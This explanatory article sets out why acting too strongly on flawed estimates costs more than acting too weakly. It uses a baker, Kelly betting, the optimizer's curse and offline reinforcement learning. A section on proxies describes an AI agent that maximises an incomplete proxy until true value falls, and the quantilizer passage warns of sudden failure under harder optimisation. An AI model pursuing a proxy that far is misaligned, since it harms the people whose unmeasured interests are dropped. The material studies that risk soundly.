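# Why overcommitting costs more than undercommitting for agents with flawed world models

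## What does it mean for an agent to overcommit?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a trading program, or a robot. Most agents estimate what each option would bring and then act on those estimates, sometimes timidly and sometimes with everything they have. Since the estimates may be wrong, an agent has to decide how far to trust them as well as which option looks best.

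*Commitment* is how strongly an agent acts on its estimates. An agent overcommits when it acts more strongly than would be best if it knew the truth, and undercommits when it acts less strongly. Research on gambling, machine learning, robust planning and AI safety has found settings in which overcommitting by some factor is worse than undercommitting by the same factor. This asymmetry depends on how much the agent stands to lose from each error, and in some settings undercommitting is worse.

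### A stall, a fallback and a dial

A baker sells bread at a weekly market. Each loaf costs her £2 to make and sells for £5, and she throws away whatever is left. Suppose 100 customers will come this week and each will want one loaf. She does not know this, so she bakes to match her estimate of demand.

| Loaves baked | Profit | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £300 |
| 25 | £75 | £225 |
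| 50 | £150 | £150 |
| 100 | £300 | £0 |
| 200 | £100 | £200 |
| 400 | −£300 | £600 |

An agent's *fallback* is what it gets if it does not act on its estimates. Hers is baking nothing, which is worth nothing. A gambler's is the money in hand, and a robot's might be whatever people usually do in its place. The number of loaves is her dial. Zero leaves her with the fallback, 100 is the best setting, and anything higher is overcommitment.

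If the baker is too cautious, she can miss out on at most the £300 she might have made, because she can always stay at home and lose nothing. Baking too many loaves has no such limit. At 400 loaves she is £600 short of the best possible result, and every further loaf adds £2 to the shortfall. This difference depends on the fallback being safe. If missing a week lost her the pitch for the rest of the year, staying at home would be the more expensive choice.

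She may bake 200 loaves because her estimate is wrong, or because she responds too strongly to an estimate that deserves little trust. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) mostly assume that people act as though their estimates were exact. They largely leave open what they call the "allowance issue", which is whether an agent should adjust its actions for its own likely error. The difference between a wrong estimate and too strong a response matters to a designer because it is often easier to change how strongly an agent responds to its estimates than to fix the estimates.

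### World models, policies and regret

The baker's estimate comes from some picture of how the market works. AI researchers call such a picture a *world model*, though they use the term loosely. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it covers predictive models, video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it more narrowly as any approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. Here, a world model means the agent's estimates of the possible outcomes of its actions and how likely each one is.

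An agent doesn't have to store these estimates as a separate component. *General agents contain world models* proves that the behaviour of an agent that can pursue many different goals is enough to reconstruct the transition function with bounded error, though the bound is trivial for agents that pursue only one-step goals. So an agent can have a flawed world model even if nobody built one into it.

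Researchers usually model a sequence of choices as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For the baker, the state might be the season and the weather forecast, the action a number of loaves, and the reward the day's profit. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "100 loaves if dry, 60 if wet", and it can include randomness. Zhu's framework is more general because the agent sees only part of the state, so its policy has to use the history of what it has seen and done.

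*Regret* is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. The last column of the baker's table lists it. Both values are calculated for the true environment and averaged over chance outcomes, so regret does not include bad luck. An estimation error that doesn't change the choice also adds no regret. Aldous and Bruss give the example of a couple who must book an outdoor or an indoor wedding venue months ahead. At a certain chance of rain, the two venues are equally good. If the couple's estimate and the true chance are both above or both below that point, they choose the better venue, so their error causes no regret, however large it is.

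### Three kinds of error

The simplest reason the baker could be wrong is noise. She has sold bread at this market on only three Saturdays, too few to estimate the average reliably. Her model may have the right form, but she has too little data to tell which version of it is correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty about which model in a set is right, when the agent takes for granted that one of them is. The classic example, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One of the 61 possible mixtures must be the true one, and repeated draws would narrow them down.

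A model of the wrong form is a harder problem. Suppose that bread sales depend on the weather, but the baker's model has room for only one average. No single average fits both wet and dry Saturdays, so her model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true environment. More data will only make her more confident in a number that is wrong in both wet and dry weather. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it models is always in something like this position, because it is smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact copy of it. If an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, its predictions are still guaranteed never to fall more than a fixed amount behind those of any hypothesis it started with. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimate of even an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it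 has no guarantee of acting well.

The economists Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for an agent that suspects all of its models of being wrong. In its most tractable form, the agent gives an action $f$ the score

$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \right\}$$

where $u$ is utility, $Q$ is the agent's own set of models, $p$ ranges over all probability models whatever, and $R$ measures how far $p$ lies from a model $q$ in the set. The agent looks for the model under which the action does worst, but a model far from its own set carries a penalty and so has less influence. The number $\lambda$ sets the agent's fear of misspecification. When $\lambda$ is small, even remote models can drag the score down. When it is infinite, only the agent's own models count, and the agent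 guards against ambiguity but not against misspecification.

Even a perfect world model does not help if the goal omits something. The baker's accounts, for instance, may leave out her sleep. An estimated score that an agent maximises in place of true value is called a *proxy*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that cover only some of what the designer cares about. One of its examples is a site that ranks content. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers include only those two in the proxy. If the proxy is their sum, an agent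 that maximises it raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

In this example, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops, while the proxy climbs throughout. Moderate optimisation helps but further optimisation does harm, so the problem is how far the agent commits to its goal as well as the goal itself. Better data about the world would not fix this, because the agent is not mistaken about anything it was asked to track.

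### What "costs more" can mean

Let $c$ be the agent's commitment, where $c = 0$ is the fallback. Let $c^*$ be the commitment that would be best if the agent knew the truth, and let $R(c)$ be the regret at commitment $c$. The claim that overcommitting is worse than undercommitting can then mean at least three things, and one can be true when another is false.

On the *slope* reading, value falls faster above the best setting than below it, so $R(c^*+d) > R(c^*-d)$ for an error of size $d$. The baker is a counterexample, because she loses £2 on a surplus loaf but £3 in profit on a missing one. We should also generally expect the direction of a small error to make little difference, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its top and the loss grows with the square of the error. Aldous and Bruss call this the "error-squared principle". They exclude unlikely events with large consequences and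 models whose behaviour changes abruptly at a critical value. A strong asymmetry of slope requires cases like those, a kink in the curve, or errors too big for the flat top to matter.

On the *factor* reading, overcommitting means multiplying the best commitment $c^*$ by some $k > 1$, and undercommitting means dividing it by $k$. The claim becomes $R(kc^*) > R(c^*/k)$. Doubling costs the baker £200 and halving costs her £150, even though each missing loaf costs her more than each surplus one. The result depends on $k$. When $k$ is 1.5, both errors cost £100. When $k$ is 1.1, undercommitting costs more, since 110 loaves cost her £20 and 91 loaves cost her £27.

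Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. Doubling moves the baker 100 loaves from the best setting, while halving moves her only 50. Even on a symmetric curve, $R(c) = a(c-c^*)^2$ for some constant $a$, the regret from multiplying the best setting by $k$ is $k^2$ times the regret from dividing it by $k$, so doubling produces four times as much regret as halving. Whether that matters in practice depends on how the errors arise. The factor reading is right for the baker if she is as likely to expect 200 customers as 50, and the slope reading is right if she is as likely to expect 150 as 50.

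The *selection* reading concerns how often each error occurs, regardless of how much harm it does. Suppose the baker has estimates for twenty markets, each as likely to be too high as too low, and takes her largest load to the market with the highest estimate. She has probably overrated that market. This tendency of the option that looks best to be worth less than its estimate is called the optimizer's curse. It would lead her to bake too much even if a surplus loaf and a missing loaf cost her the same. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a related imbalance, in which a single badly overrated option can by itself cause large regret, while underrating does little harm as long as at least one good option is not underrated.

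Average regret depends on both how harmful and how likely each error is, so these effects can add up or offset one another. The claim to test is therefore that overcommitting should cause more regret than undercommitting when the fallback is tolerable and the errors are large, multiplicative, or filtered through the agent's choice of whichever option looks best.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) deals with agents who are over- or underconfident about their own ability and can switch to a different model. Overconfidence has better stability properties than underconfidence, so a bias towards overcommitment might persist even where it does more harm than undercommitment.

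### Four settings and their dials

The four settings below test these readings, and each has its own adjustable parameter. They also involve different kinds of error, so a result in one does not automatically apply to another.

In betting, the level of commitment is the share of wealth that a gambler stakes. The benchmark is the Kelly stake, the share that makes wealth grow fastest when the gambler knows the odds. The fallback is to keep the money. The usual error is noise in the gambler's estimate of the probability of winning.

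In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program must find a good policy from a fixed dataset of past records, without trying anything new. How far it commits depends on its degree of pessimism, which Buckman and colleagues write as a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the program takes the data at face value. As $\alpha$ rises, it lowers its estimates for policies whose value is uncertain, and so commits less. Their analysis is about noise from limited data. In one family of these algorithms, the program falls back on the behaviour already in the records.

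In worst-case planning, the agent solves a *robust MDP* by looking for the policy that does best under the least favourable model in an uncertainty set, the set of models it treats as possible. The agent commits more as this set shrinks, and a set with a single model amounts to full commitment. This setting overlaps with offline learning, since one of the pessimistic methods that Buckman and colleagues study is equivalent to building a robust MDP from the data and solving it. A larger set protects against a model of the wrong form only if it is large enough to include the true model.

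Quantilizing is the setting aimed most directly at goals that omit something. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, $q$. This fraction controls how hard the agent optimises. At $q = 1$ the agent draws from the base distribution unchanged, which is its fallback, and as $q$ shrinks it comes closer to a pure maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant regard this kind of control as risky in itself, because optimising harder will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

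## Why does betting too much cost more than betting too little?

Betting is the simplest of the four settings because anyone who knows the odds can calculate exactly what each stake is worth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads as often as he likes at even money, so he wins or loses the amount he stakes. His *edge*, the average profit per pound staked, is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20p.

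Since every pound he stakes earns 20p on average, he gets the highest average wealth by staking everything on every toss, but he then loses it all the first time the coin lands tails. Very small stakes are safe but earn him almost nothing. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) starts from this dilemma and the compromise that John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed in 1956. Thorp had used Kelly's rule in blackjack and later used it to run investment funds.

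### The Kelly stake

Suppose the gambler always stakes the same fraction $f$ of what he has. A win multiplies his wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses, in whatever order, he has $(1+f)^W(1-f)^L$ times what he started with. Now take the logarithm and divide by the number of bets. Over many bets the share of wins settles at $p$, the probability of winning, so the result settles at

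$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is the growth rate, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet. Its slope is $p/(1+f) - (1-p)/(1-f)$, which is zero at the Kelly stake, $f^* = 2p-1$. At even money the Kelly stake equals the edge, so for this coin it is 20% of wealth. If a win pays $b$ pounds per pound staked, the same steps give $f^* = (bp-(1-p))/b$, the edge divided by the odds.

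| Stake | Growth rate per bet | £100 after 60 wins and 40 losses | £100 after 100 bets, averaged over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | £450 | £724 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | £749 | £5,050 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | £437 | £33,900 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | £78 | £220,000 |
| 50% | −0.0340 | £3 | £1,380,000 |

A gambler who starts with £100 and stakes half his wealth on each even-money bet can win 60 bets out of 100 and finish with about £3. He needs a 100% gain to recover from a 50% loss, but each win adds only 50%. The average in the last column keeps rising because a few very lucky runs dominate it.

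Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. With probability one, the gambler's wealth eventually passes any target if he stakes less than this and shrinks towards zero if he stakes more, even though every bet is in his favour. For a coin that wins 53% of the time, Thorp puts the Kelly stake at 6% and the point where growth turns negative at just under 12%.

### Where the asymmetry lies

For small errors of equal size, betting too much and betting too little reduce growth by almost the same amount. In the table, staking ten percentage points too little reduces growth by 0.0051 per bet, and staking ten points too much reduces it by 0.0054. Growth does not drop sharply just above the Kelly stake, though popular accounts can make it sound that way. The penalties for small errors are this close even though Thorp calls overbetting much more harmful than underbetting and the online essay *Never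 Go Full Kelly* warns that the peak's symmetrical look is misleading.

An approximation makes this easier to see. When $f$ is small, $\ln(1+f)$ is close to $f - f^2/2$, and the growth rate is close to

$$g(f) \approx \mu f - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2$$

where $\mu$ is the edge. The term $\mu f$ is the average profit, and $f^2/2$ is what the ups and downs cost him. This curve is a parabola, symmetric about its peak at $f = \mu$. A gambler who stakes $c$ times the Kelly stake earns $2c - c^2$ of the best growth rate. Half Kelly keeps 75% of it, and so does one and a half times Kelly. Double Kelly keeps nothing. At triple Kelly, wealth shrinks three times as fast as it would have grown at the Kelly stake. The exact curve is a little steeper on the high side, which is why the 60% coin already loses slightly at double Kelly.

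Betting $c$ times the optimal stake therefore gives a regret of $(c-1)^2$ of the best growth rate. The asymmetry arises mostly because the errors are compared as factors. Doubling the stake misses the optimum by twice as much as halving it, so on this symmetric curve it loses four times as much growth. On the exact curve for the 60% coin, the ratio is about 4.4.

The parabola understates the loss from betting far too much. Like the baker, the gambler can lose only a limited amount by being too cautious, here at most 0.0201 of growth per bet. But as his stake approaches 100% of his money, his growth rate falls without limit.

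Betting too much is also riskier than betting too little. In an idealised version of the game with continuous betting, Thorp gives the chance of ever falling to a fraction $x$ of starting wealth as $x^{2/c-1}$, where $c$ is the bet as a multiple of the Kelly stake. The chance of losing half the starting money is 12.5% for a half Kelly gambler, 50% for a full Kelly gambler and 79% for someone betting one and a half times Kelly. That last gambler's money grows no faster than the half Kelly gambler's, yet he is more than six times as likely to lose half of it. Raising the bet past the Kelly stake increases risk and lowers growth, which is why Ziemba and MacLean conclude in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that nobody should bet more than that.

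### What a noisy estimate does

Now suppose the gambler doesn't know his odds. His true edge is 10%, but he thinks it is 20% half the time and zero the other half, so his estimates are right on average. If he stakes full Kelly on each estimate, he bets double Kelly half the time, which earns nothing, and doesn't bet the other half. If he stakes half Kelly, he bets 10% whenever he overestimates, which is the right stake for his true edge, so he gets half the best growth rate.

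The curve in this example is the symmetric parabola, and the two errors are equally large and equally likely. Multiplying every stake by the same fraction still helps, because it reduces the largest stakes most, and the bettor places those when his estimate is too high.

The general case works the same way. Let the estimate $\hat\mu$ average out at the true edge $\mu$ with standard error $s$, and let the gambler stake $c\hat\mu$, betting on the other side whenever the estimate is negative. His expected growth rate is

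$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\mu\hat\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\hat\mu^2\right] = \frac{\mu^2}{2}\left[2c - c^2\left(1 + (s/\mu)^2\right)\right]$$

Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the profit term, which is proportional to the estimate. They don't cancel in the cost term, because the average square of a noisy estimate is $\mu^2 + s^2$, which is more than $\mu^2$. So unbiased noise leaves the average profit alone and adds to the cost. Expected growth is highest at

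$$c = \frac{1}{1+(s/\mu)^2}$$

and at that multiplier the gambler keeps the fraction $c$ of the best growth rate. The table shows expected growth as a share of what he would earn if he knew his edge.

| Standard error ÷ true edge | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Best multiplier | Growth at best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
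| 2 | −300% | −25% | 0.2 | 20% |

Half Kelly is a sensible default when the standard error is about as large as the edge. Full Kelly does slightly better when the standard error is half the edge, but even half Kelly loses money when it is twice the edge.

Baker and McHale reached a similar rule in 2013 by treating the unknown win probability as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. *Never Go Full Kelly* reports their rule of thumb as multiplying the Kelly stake by $1 - 1/(1+SR^2)$, where $SR$ is the edge divided by its standard deviation. When that standard deviation is the standard error, this is equivalent to the formula above. *Modified Kelly Criteria* uses decision theory and also gets stakes below Kelly's in every case it covers, although their size depends heavily on how it scores losses.

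A gambler who can't bet on the other side is better protected, because he doesn't bet when his estimate is negative. Aldous and Bruss analyse this version with normally distributed errors. When the standard error equals the edge, their formula gives full Kelly 24% of the best growth rate instead of zero. They looked briefly for an adjustment that would do better and found it difficult. Half Kelly would do better at this level of noise, earning about 60% of the best rate. But no single multiplier below 1 beats full Kelly at every level of noise, and the gambler doesn't know which level he faces, because the formula contains the true edge he is trying to estimate. If he uses his estimate in the formula instead, he cuts his stake least when the estimate is most inflated.

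A gambler with a record of many similar bets can get around this. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) replaces the squared true edge with the typical squared edge across such bets. The resulting multiplier is also the factor by which Bayes' rule would shrink his estimate of the edge, so if he has already shrunk the estimate, he should bet the full Kelly stake for the shrunken value.

Uncertainty about a probability doesn't hurt a gambler who stakes the same fraction of his money every time, because his stake doesn't follow his errors. This is why a simulation in *Why fractional Kelly* (2023) seems to show that uncertainty is little reason to bet less. The gambler bets on a 70% chance, for which the Kelly stake is 40%, but the true probability $p$ varies from bet to bet with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best stake falls only to 38%, and to 36% with a deviation of 20 points.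 For a fixed stake, the growth rate is a linear function of $p$, so only the average of $p$ matters. The small drops probably come from chance in the simulation and from capping probabilities at 100%.

### Why practitioners stake less

Another of Thorp's reasons for fractional Kelly is that estimated edges are usually too high. He compares three stakes when the true edge is 0.5, 1, or 1.5 times the estimate. Growth here is a multiple of what the gambler expects from full Kelly.

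| True edge ÷ estimated edge | Half Kelly | Full Kelly | 1.5 × Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

If the three rows were equally likely, full Kelly would average 1 and the other two 0.75 each, so growth would be no reason to stake less. It becomes a reason only if the top row is more likely than the bottom one. Thorp gives several reasons to expect that. Investors find trading systems by searching old data, so some of the patterns they find are due to chance. A system that works attracts money, which erodes the advantage, and commissions and tax rules change. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, he may get tired and make mistakes, or the dealer may shuffle badly or cheat.

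Thorp advises assuming that the true edge is below the estimate and cutting the stake enough to keep growth above zero. If the estimate was right, a stake between half and full Kelly gives up at most a quarter of the maximum growth. He followed this advice in a 1994 sports betting trial, using deliberately conservative estimates, and made $123,000 on a $50,000 bankroll in 101 days.

His figures for the American stock market show how sensitive the Kelly stake is to the estimated average return. The stake, as a multiple of the investor's wealth, is $(m-r)/\sigma^2$, where $m$ is the average return, $r$ the interest rate and $\sigma$ the volatility. With $m$ at 11%, $r$ at 6% and $\sigma$ at 15%, an investor should hold 2.2 times her wealth in shares and borrow the difference. If the true average return is 8.5%, the right stake is 1.1 times her wealth. She is then holding twice the Kelly stake,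 and her money grows no faster than it would have at the interest rate.

She would struggle to detect that error. With volatility of 15%, nine years of returns give a standard error of five percentage points, as large as the whole edge over the interest rate. By the formula above, she should bet half Kelly, and full Kelly has no expected growth beyond interest. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 36 years of data, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

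Ziemba and MacLean cite work by Ziemba and Vijay Chopra which found that, in typical investment models, errors in average returns matter about 20 times as much as errors in covariances, which describe how investments move together. For investors who maximise log wealth, errors in averages, variances and covariances matter in a ratio of roughly 100 to 3 to 1. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) describes a further problem with the usual method of putting estimates straight into the Kelly formula. When log returns are normally distributed, this method overstates the right stakes on average. One corrected estimator removes the bias and another minimises lost growth, and both are forms of fractional Kelly.

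Ziemba and MacLean also report a simulation of overbetting that compares mixtures of American shares and treasury bills over 40 years, with 3,000 runs for each mixture and a starting wealth of 1,000. At about half Kelly, the average final wealth was 30,937, and 2,996 runs finished ahead. At 1.57 times Kelly, the average was 895,952, but only 1,875 runs finished ahead, and the worst ended more than 100 million in debt.

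These errors are all wrong numbers in a model that otherwise has the right form. Leaving out a possible outcome can do more damage. *Why fractional Kelly* gives the example of a share that has a 60% chance of rising by a quarter and a 40% chance of falling by a quarter, for which the Kelly stake is 80% of wealth. If there is also a 1% chance that the share becomes worthless, the best stake drops to about half of wealth. If that chance is 2%, an investor who still stakes 80% has a negative growth rate, even if she estimated the ordinary rises and falls perfectly.

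### Leaning towards the other side's odds

Bill Benter used Kelly's rule to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. He and a partner lost $120,000 in their first season, which ended in 1986. He later reported significant profits over five years from a computer system that combined its own estimate of each horse's chances with the chances implied by the public's bets. Ziemba and MacLean include his results among the unusually smooth records of gamblers who used Kelly's methods.

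Mixing in the public's odds has much the same effect as staking less. Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, considers a bettor who weights his own probability by $c$ and the probability implied by the odds by $1-c$. Full Kelly on that average is exactly $c$ times his original Kelly stake. For the 60% coin at even money, equal weights give a probability of 55% and a stake of 10%, which is half Kelly. Benter's statistical method wasn't a simple average, so the match is only approximate for him. Still, a natural way to interpret fractional Kelly is as the stake of someone who thinks the other side may know something too.

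But a fixed multiplier doesn't protect against every opponent. Zambrano studies a puzzle that the computer scientist Todd Proebsting sent to Thorp. A gambler who believes an event has a 50% chance gets odds of 2 to 1 and stakes 25% of his wealth. The bookmaker then improves the odds to 5 to 1, and Kelly's rule tells him to add another 22.5%. He now has 47.5% at risk, although he would have staked only 40% if the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the start. If the bookmaker keeps improving the odds, the gambler can end up risking almost all his wealth on a single event. Zambrano proves that this can happen to fractional Kelly bettors too. Bettors limit the damage if they rapidly lose confidence in winning as the odds they are offered improve.

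*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) describes fractional Kelly as the usual remedy for short-term risk, but treats the growth lost to bad estimates as an open problem. In one of its examples, a share rises by half or falls by a third each period, with equal probability, and a bond pays 5%. The Kelly investor puts 20% of her wealth in the share. An investor who wrongly thinks the share triples or loses two thirds puts in 46%, more than twice the Kelly amount, and her wealth grows more slowly than if she had held only the bond.

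Lillo and colleagues propose adding a put option, which pays out when the share falls. With correct estimates, the option makes no difference to growth. If the investor misjudges the size of the price swings, a portfolio with the option can do better or worse than one without it, depending on whether she overestimated or underestimated them. The researchers show that, in a simple market where the price can move to only two values at each step, a suitable mixture of two Kelly portfolios is robust to such mistakes in the long run.

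### Samuelson's objection

All of these comparisons measure success by the growth rate, and so by the logarithm of wealth. The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades that people need not care about that. He argued, including in a 1979 paper, that someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth should follow Kelly, but someone with different preferences should generally bet differently, however many bets there are. According to Zambrano, he later called the Kelly criterion a "complete swindle".

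The best stake on the 60% coin depends heavily on the gambler's utility function. A gambler whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 38% of it, one with logarithmic utility should stake 20%, and one with a utility of $-1/w$, where $w$ is wealth, should stake 10%. A 20% stake is therefore too small for the first gambler and an overcommitment for the third.

An agent with linear utility values every extra pound equally, so it ranks stakes by expected wealth, shown in the last column of the first table. By that measure, a stake of 50% beats the Kelly stake by a factor of more than 270, and a stake of 100% does better still. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) points out that staking everything multiplies expected wealth by $(2p)^N$ over $N$ bets, but pays only if the gambler wins all of them. Over ten tosses of the 60%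 coin, the gambler has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting wealth and otherwise ends with nothing, which averages to about 6.2 times the starting wealth. For an agent with linear utility, no stake is too large while the edge is positive, so an estimation error matters only if it gets the sign of the edge wrong.

Kelly's defenders accept the mathematical objections to the criterion. Thomas Cover, an information theorist quoted by Zambrano, replied that it still has the objective property of a better growth rate than any other strategy. Ziemba and MacLean accept Samuelson's analytic points and say that nobody claimed the rule was best for other utility functions. They also reject the idea that Kelly always leaves the investor richer than other strategies would, because in some runs of their own simulations the investor loses most of the money despite very good investments.

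*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* gives a different defence of the logarithm, one that doesn't depend on taste. When gains and losses multiply, average wealth describes a crowd of gamblers playing side by side, most of whom do badly while a few become immensely rich. The average growth of log wealth describes what happens to one gambler over time. That gives someone who keeps reinvesting a good reason to look at the growth rate, but it doesn't answer Samuelson. A strategy that will almost certainly come out ahead can still have lower expected utility, and an agent with linear utility may knowingly prefer a small chance of immense wealth.

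The penalty for overbetting therefore depends on gains compounding and on the agent minding large proportional losses. Many people seem to mind them more than logarithmic utility implies. Thorp found that most gamblers and investors he knew of strongly preferred to bet about half Kelly, for safety and peace of mind. Ziemba and MacLean report that Samuelson himself thought a utility of $-1/w$, which corresponds to roughly half Kelly, fitted the data on investors well.

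## Why do errors in its estimates push an agent to overcommit?

If an agent's estimates are right on average, it is as likely to overrate a single option as to underrate it. But when it compares many options, the one that looks best usually does so partly because the agent has overrated it, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size in some simple cases.

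### The highest of many estimates

Suppose an agent has 100 options, all worth exactly zero. Its estimate of each one is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5. An agent that believes that estimate and picks the option expects to gain about 2.5 but gains nothing.

| Number of worthless options | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it beats a fallback known to be worth 1 |
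|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.99% |

The gap grows slowly with the number of options $n$ and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6. But it doesn't take many options to do harm. As the last column shows, an agent with one worthless option wrongly gives up its fallback about one time in six, and with a hundred it practically always does.

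Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, has a short proof that this doesn't depend on normal errors or equal values. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ the agent's estimate. Let $x^*$ be the option that is really best and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(\hat x) - f(x^*) \;\ge\; \hat f(x^*) - f(x^*)$$

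The first step holds because no option is worth more than $x^*$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat x$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, must average zero or more.

Errors do less harm when the options share them. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the curse disappears. If a baker misjudges the price of flour, the estimates for every market are off in the same way, so the mistake doesn't favour any of them.

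### Disappointment is not regret

An agent that picks one of 100 worthless options has lost nothing by its choice, since the other 99 were worthless too. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the relationship exact for experiments that compare several treatments. In the notation above, their identity is

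$$\underbrace{f(x^*) - f(\hat x)}_{\text{regret}} = \underbrace{\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)}_{\text{disappointment}} - \left[\hat f(\hat x) - f(x^*)\right]$$

The bracket is how far the winning estimate exceeds the best option's value. With 100 worthless options, both terms average 2.5 and regret is zero.

Disappointment and regret can move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with a standard error of 1. As $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 1, disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler (2007). That correction to their paper replaces the 0.22 first printed for $\Delta = 1$. Regret rises from 0 to at least 0.27 over the same range, because at $\Delta = 1$ the agent picks the wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time.

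So the curse causes large losses only under certain conditions. One is that the agent has a fallback it knows well, as in the table above. Another is that the stake depends on the estimate. Suppose a gambler tests 100 betting systems on 625 even-money bets each, and none of them has any edge. The standard error of each estimated edge is 4%, so the best system will appear to have an edge of about 10%. If he then stakes the full Kelly share, 10% of his wealth, on each bet, his wealth will shrink by about 0.5% per bet in the long run, whereas he would lose nothing if he chose the same system but didn't bet on it.

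### One overrated option is enough

A third condition is that the options differ in value and the agent is badly wrong about some of them. Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on regret that covers this case for any set of options and any proxy $\hat f$:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \Big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \Big)$$

The infimum, written inf, is the smallest value an expression can take across the options, and the supremum, sup, is the largest. Each option falls short of the best one by some amount, and the agent may also underrate it. The first term is the smallest sum of these two amounts for any option, so one good option with a fair estimate keeps it small. The second term is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the agent overrates nothing by much.

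Suppose the baker can go to one of four markets, where she would really make £300, £280, £100 and £0. The table gives the two terms of the bound for five patterns of error.

| Error | Her estimates (£) | True profit at her choice | First term | Second term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrates the first and third | 100, 280, 0, 0 | £280 | 20 | 0 | £20 |
| Underrates all four by £200 | 100, 80, −100, −200 | £300 | 200 | −200 | £0 |
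| Underrates both good markets | 50, 50, 100, 0 | £100 | 200 | 0 | £200 |
| Overrates the worst | 300, 280, 100, 310 | £0 | −10 | 310 | £300 |
| Overrates the third | 300, 280, 290, 0 | £300 | 0 | 190 | £0 |

If she underestimates her best market by £200, she loses only £20 by going to the second-best, which is nearly as good. She loses a lot this way only if she underestimates every good market at once. But one large overestimate is enough to send her to a market where she earns nothing, even if her estimates of the other three are exactly right.

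The last row shows that the bound can be much too pessimistic. The two copies of $f(x)$ in the first term cancel, which leaves $f(x^*) - \hat f(x)$, and this is smallest at the option the agent chooses. The bound is therefore Berman and colleagues' identity, except that it replaces the agent's disappointment in its actual choice with the largest disappointment it could have had in any choice. An overrated option that doesn't come top does no harm, but the bound still counts it. The theorem describes the worst case but doesn't establish how often an agent will meet it.

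### Are most policies bad?

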